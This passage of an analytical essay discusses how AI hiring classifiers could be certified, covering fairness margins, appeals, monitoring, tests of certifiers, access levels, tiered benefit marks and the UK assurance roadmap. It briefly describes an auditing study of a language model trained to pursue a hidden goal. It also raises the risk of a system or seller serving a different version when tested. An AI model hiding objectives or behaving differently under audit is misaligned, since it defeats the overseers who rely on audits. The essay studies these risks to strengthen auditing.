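| All | 1,200 | 900 | 75.0% | 72.5% to 77.5% |
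| Men | 600 | 462 | 77.0% | 73.6% to 80.4% |
| Women | 600 | 438 | 73.0% | 69.4% to 76.6% |
| Under 55 | 1,080 | 820 | 75.9% | 73.4% to 78.5% |
| 55 and over | 120 | 80 | 66.7% | 58.2% to 75.1% |

The measured gap between men and women is 4 points, and the true gap could be as large as 8.9, which is within the limit of 10. The measured gap between younger and older applicants is 9.3 points, which a box-checking assessor would also pass, but the true gap could be as large as 18, so the classifier fails. The seller could pay to test four times as many older applicants, which would reduce the margin of error from about 9 points to 5. The seller couldn't drop older applicants from the operating domain, because the panel fixed the domain and the groups beforehand.

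With a limit of 5 points, the classifier would have failed on sex as well. Choosing between 5 and 10 points is a value judgement, so the panel should include employers, people who represent applicants, and experts on discrimination. Since fairness measures conflict, the panel also has to choose one in advance.

**Effect on hiring.** *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring tool that lists candidates over several pages, which makes those on the first page much more likely to get an interview. The tool's scores could have equal error rates across groups and still lead to unequal hiring. To detect this, employers could use the tool for a randomly chosen half of their vacancies and compare who gets interviews, who gets hired and how the new staff perform with the other half.

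**Appeals.** Employers would have to tell every applicant about the classifier, because applicants can't appeal against a program they don't know about. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reports in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights. The assessor already has 300 suitable applications that the classifier rejected in the test. It could submit some of them under invented names, appeal against the rejections and count how many the employer reverses.

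**Monitoring.** None of the papers that Rismani and colleagues read discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring. A regular check of this classifier would take fairly little work, since reading 1,000 rejected CVs at three minutes each takes 50 hours. If the program forwards 75% of suitable applicants, about 65 of those 1,000 CVs should come from suitable people, and that number would typically vary by about eight by chance. If the share forwarded fell to 60%, the number would rise to about 100.

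### Testing the certifier

A careless assessor could fill in the same nine fields, so certifiers need tests of their own.

The simplest check on a certifier is to publish how many applicants it refuses. Buyers should worry if it has never refused anyone, but a single percentage, such as TRUSTe's claim that 12% of websites failed, reveals little because a certifier could raise it by counting incomplete forms. A certifier should also publish its reasons for refusing applicants, how many applicants gave up, and how many certificates it later withdrew. The Alliance for Audited Media names only the companies that pass its ethical AI certification, so outsiders can't calculate its refusal rate.

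Two assessors could also judge the same system without knowing each other's verdict. The scheme's owner would have to allow for chance agreement. If both assessors pass 90% of products at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so 85% agreement would barely beat guessing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call for "periodic review of inter-certifier consistency" but report no trial of it. New York has made a similar comparison between public officials rather than certifiers. The State Comptroller's staff rechecked the companies whose bias audits the city had reviewed and found far more potential violations than the city had.

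Two assessors can agree because they use the same poor checklist. Investigators can detect a poor checklist by submitting products with known faults. In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had submitted 20 invented products to Energy Star, the American energy-efficiency label, and obtained certification for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. A regulator could test an AI certifier by submitting a hiring classifier that lowers the score of anyone who mentions parental leave.

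In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditors by training a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The experiment involved a general-purpose model and research teams, so it doesn't indicate how well commercial assessors would do at auditing a classifier.

Laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. Each laboratory gets a score:

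*z* = (reported value − reference value) / standard deviation allowed

A *z* score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory, and one above 3 or below −3 is unsatisfactory. Suppose an organiser sends twenty assessors a classifier that forwards 75% of suitable applicants, and allows a standard deviation of two percentage points. An assessor who reports 82% has a *z* score of 3.5 and fails. The organiser would need applications whose correct labels experts agree on, which is harder than preparing a water sample with a known amount of lead. The closest equivalent in AI described so far is the annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. It gives every entrant the same questions, but it tests software rather than the assessors who would use it.

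### Documents, queries and full access

What an assessor can find out also depends on what the seller lets it examine.

| Access | What the assessor can learn about the hiring classifier | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Who chose the threshold and why, and which tests the seller reports | Whether the program behaves as described |
| Queries | Error rates on new applications, and the effect of changing one detail in a CV | The developers' reasons, and faults that no query triggers |
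| Model and training data | Which groups the data lacks, whether test cases were in the data, and what the program calculates internally | How employers use the scores |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that assessors should at least be able to query the finished model. Access to the training data and procedure can't replace this, because the same data or procedure can produce very different models. Queries also work the same way on products built with different technology, so assessors can use one standard test for all of them.

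The paper also argues that a company's recruiters can behave better than usual during a test, whereas an AI system's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. This is true only if the assessor queries the version customers use, at the same threshold. A seller could connect the assessor to a different version, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. The assessor should take real job applications from customers' records, rerun them and check that the scores match.

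Queries can't establish what the developers intended, and they may miss rare faults. In the experiment with the hidden goal, the three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. One team's failure is weak evidence, but full access makes more methods possible.

For this certificate, however, employers hold most of the missing evidence. Even a seller that shared its entire model and all its data couldn't supply records of who got hired, how they performed or how many appeals succeeded. A certifier therefore needs contracts with some of the employers that buy from the seller.

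### The Digital Trust Council's proof of benefit

In a paper published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover good outcomes as well as the absence of harm. None of the ten governance instruments they compared requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They propose several tiers, the lowest of which companies could reach with evidence that many already have, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes.

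One model for this is LEED, a rating for green buildings with four levels. A building can earn any of them without doing well in every area. Another model is SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data. It spread without any legal requirement because large buyers began to demand it from their suppliers.

A certificate should cover whether a classifier is beneficial, even though a lift certificate doesn't establish that anyone needs the lift. An employer can decide for itself whether the classifier saves enough time to be worth the price, but applicants don't choose it and are harmed by its mistakes. The certificate should therefore include a comparison between the classifier and recruiters who work without it.

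Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the people affected to help define benefit, but they propose no specific measure or threshold. Recruiters and applicants could easily disagree about whether a hiring program is beneficial, since it may save recruiters a thousand hours by rejecting people they would have hired.

The tiers carry risks too. If sellers could earn partial credit, as buildings can under LEED, excellent documentation might offset a high error rate among older applicants, so each field needs its own minimum. Many buyers will notice the mark but not the tier, so a lower-tier mark should carry a plain statement of what is missing, such as "not tested against job performance".

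### Criterion audits

Lam and colleagues model their proposal on financial auditing. In a "criterion audit", an independent auditor checks a system against published criteria, each of which must allow a clear verdict. The company submits evidence, and the auditor verifies it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes the result for each criterion and an overall outcome, such as pass or fail.

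One set of criteria written for New York's hiring law goes beyond the bias figures the law requires. The company must also have assessed the risks of its tool and made somebody accountable for bias, and that person must have influence over changes to the product.

A published verdict would improve on the city's law, under which no result counts as a failure. But most of the criteria on bias require the company to define, justify or disclose something, so a classifier with an impact ratio of 0.3 could apparently pass if its maker had analysed it carefully. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their audit depends on the law behind it, and that overly restrictive legal requirements can turn it into a checklist.

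They prefer auditors to verify the company's own tests instead of running new ones. This is cheaper, and they argue that auditors who run a test themselves may lack the distance to judge it. That is a good reason to have a second person check the tester's work, but not to let the seller do the testing. A certifier could follow the Gujarat model, with one assessor testing the classifier and another retesting a sample.

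Financial auditors can also issue a "disclaimer of opinion", in which they decline to give a verdict and explain why. A disclaimer would suit the draft certificate's result for older applicants, because the test was too small to establish whether the gap was acceptable.

Everyone who wrote the paper works for BABL AI, which sells these audits, but they acknowledge that little or nothing stops auditors from making their audits as easy as possible to pass, and that companies can shop around for a favourable opinion. Better criteria alone can't solve that problem.

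### The United Kingdom's roadmap

The British government has focused on the assessors. Its science department, DSIT, published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. "Assurance" here covers all work, including certification, that measures and communicates whether AI systems are trustworthy. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

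The government considered certifying the people who do this work, certifying their processes, or accrediting their firms. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government judged the market too new for general requirements on firms and decided to build a profession first. Personal certificates are weak evidence about a product, but they make more sense for assessors, whose competence directly affects whether a product's certificate is right.

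In June 2026, the government launched a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assessors need from companies. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and its article *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives the initial term as one year. The members include the standards body BSI, which sells AI certification. The industry association techUK runs an advisory group for companies. BSI and techUK both have useful experience and a commercial interest in how demanding the rules are.

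According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), all three pieces of work were still under way in September, and the field still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. An earlier techUK article, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), predicts that professional certification will start with AI auditors.

The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Through it, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards, is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement service. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, written before the event on 10 November 2026, promises repeatable and comparable ways to assess AI and quantify uncertainty.

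This is the most promising part of the roadmap, because an organisation with that expertise could run proficiency tests for assessors. The centre asked for evidence until 9 October on which testing problems to address first. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that buyers need to know how far a result applies in their own setting, where the data, workflow and human oversight may differ. However, the roadmap's first steps don't create a body to set limits for a hiring classifier, and a voluntary code of ethics for assessors won't stop sellers from choosing the most lenient assessor.

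### Cost, trade secrets and large firms

Small companies could object that the draft certificate is too expensive. Two recruiters would each spend three minutes on each of the 6,000 applications, or 600 hours in total. The 600 extra interviews would take an hour each, and monitoring would take 200 hours a year. The first year would therefore take 1,400 hours of work, less than one full-time job, and the assessor's fee would be extra. A company that sells to hundreds of employers could afford this, but a start-up with three customers probably couldn't.

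The delay may be a bigger problem than the cost, since evidence on job performance takes at least a year to collect. A certifier could issue a provisional certificate with job performance marked "not yet tested". The certificate should lapse if the evidence doesn't arrive, or sellers would have little reason to finish the work.

Sellers also worry about trade secrets. Queries address most of this concern because they reveal a program's answers but not its code or training data. If an assessor needs full access, it can work on the seller's computers under a confidentiality agreement that still lets it publish the results. *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that companies may withhold information without clear guidance, so the consortium's map could help if buyers insist on it.

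A seller that publishes its error rates gives critics and rejected applicants evidence to use against it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a competitor that discloses little avoids this problem. A certification scheme can require the same figures from everyone it certifies, but only buyers or the law can make uncertified competitors publish theirs.

Large firms would have an advantage because they can spread a fixed cost over more customers. A public laboratory could reduce that cost by maintaining one set of job applications that have already been judged for each common kind of work, and testing every seller's program on it for a modest fee. The laboratory would have to keep the applications secret and replace them regularly, or sellers would train their programs on them.

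Large firms can also push the work onto their customers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that powerful AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify risks. The draft certificate could make this worse, because it requires employers to run interviews, handle appeals and report results. The scheme should therefore make the seller pay for that work, and withdraw the certificate if the reports stop.
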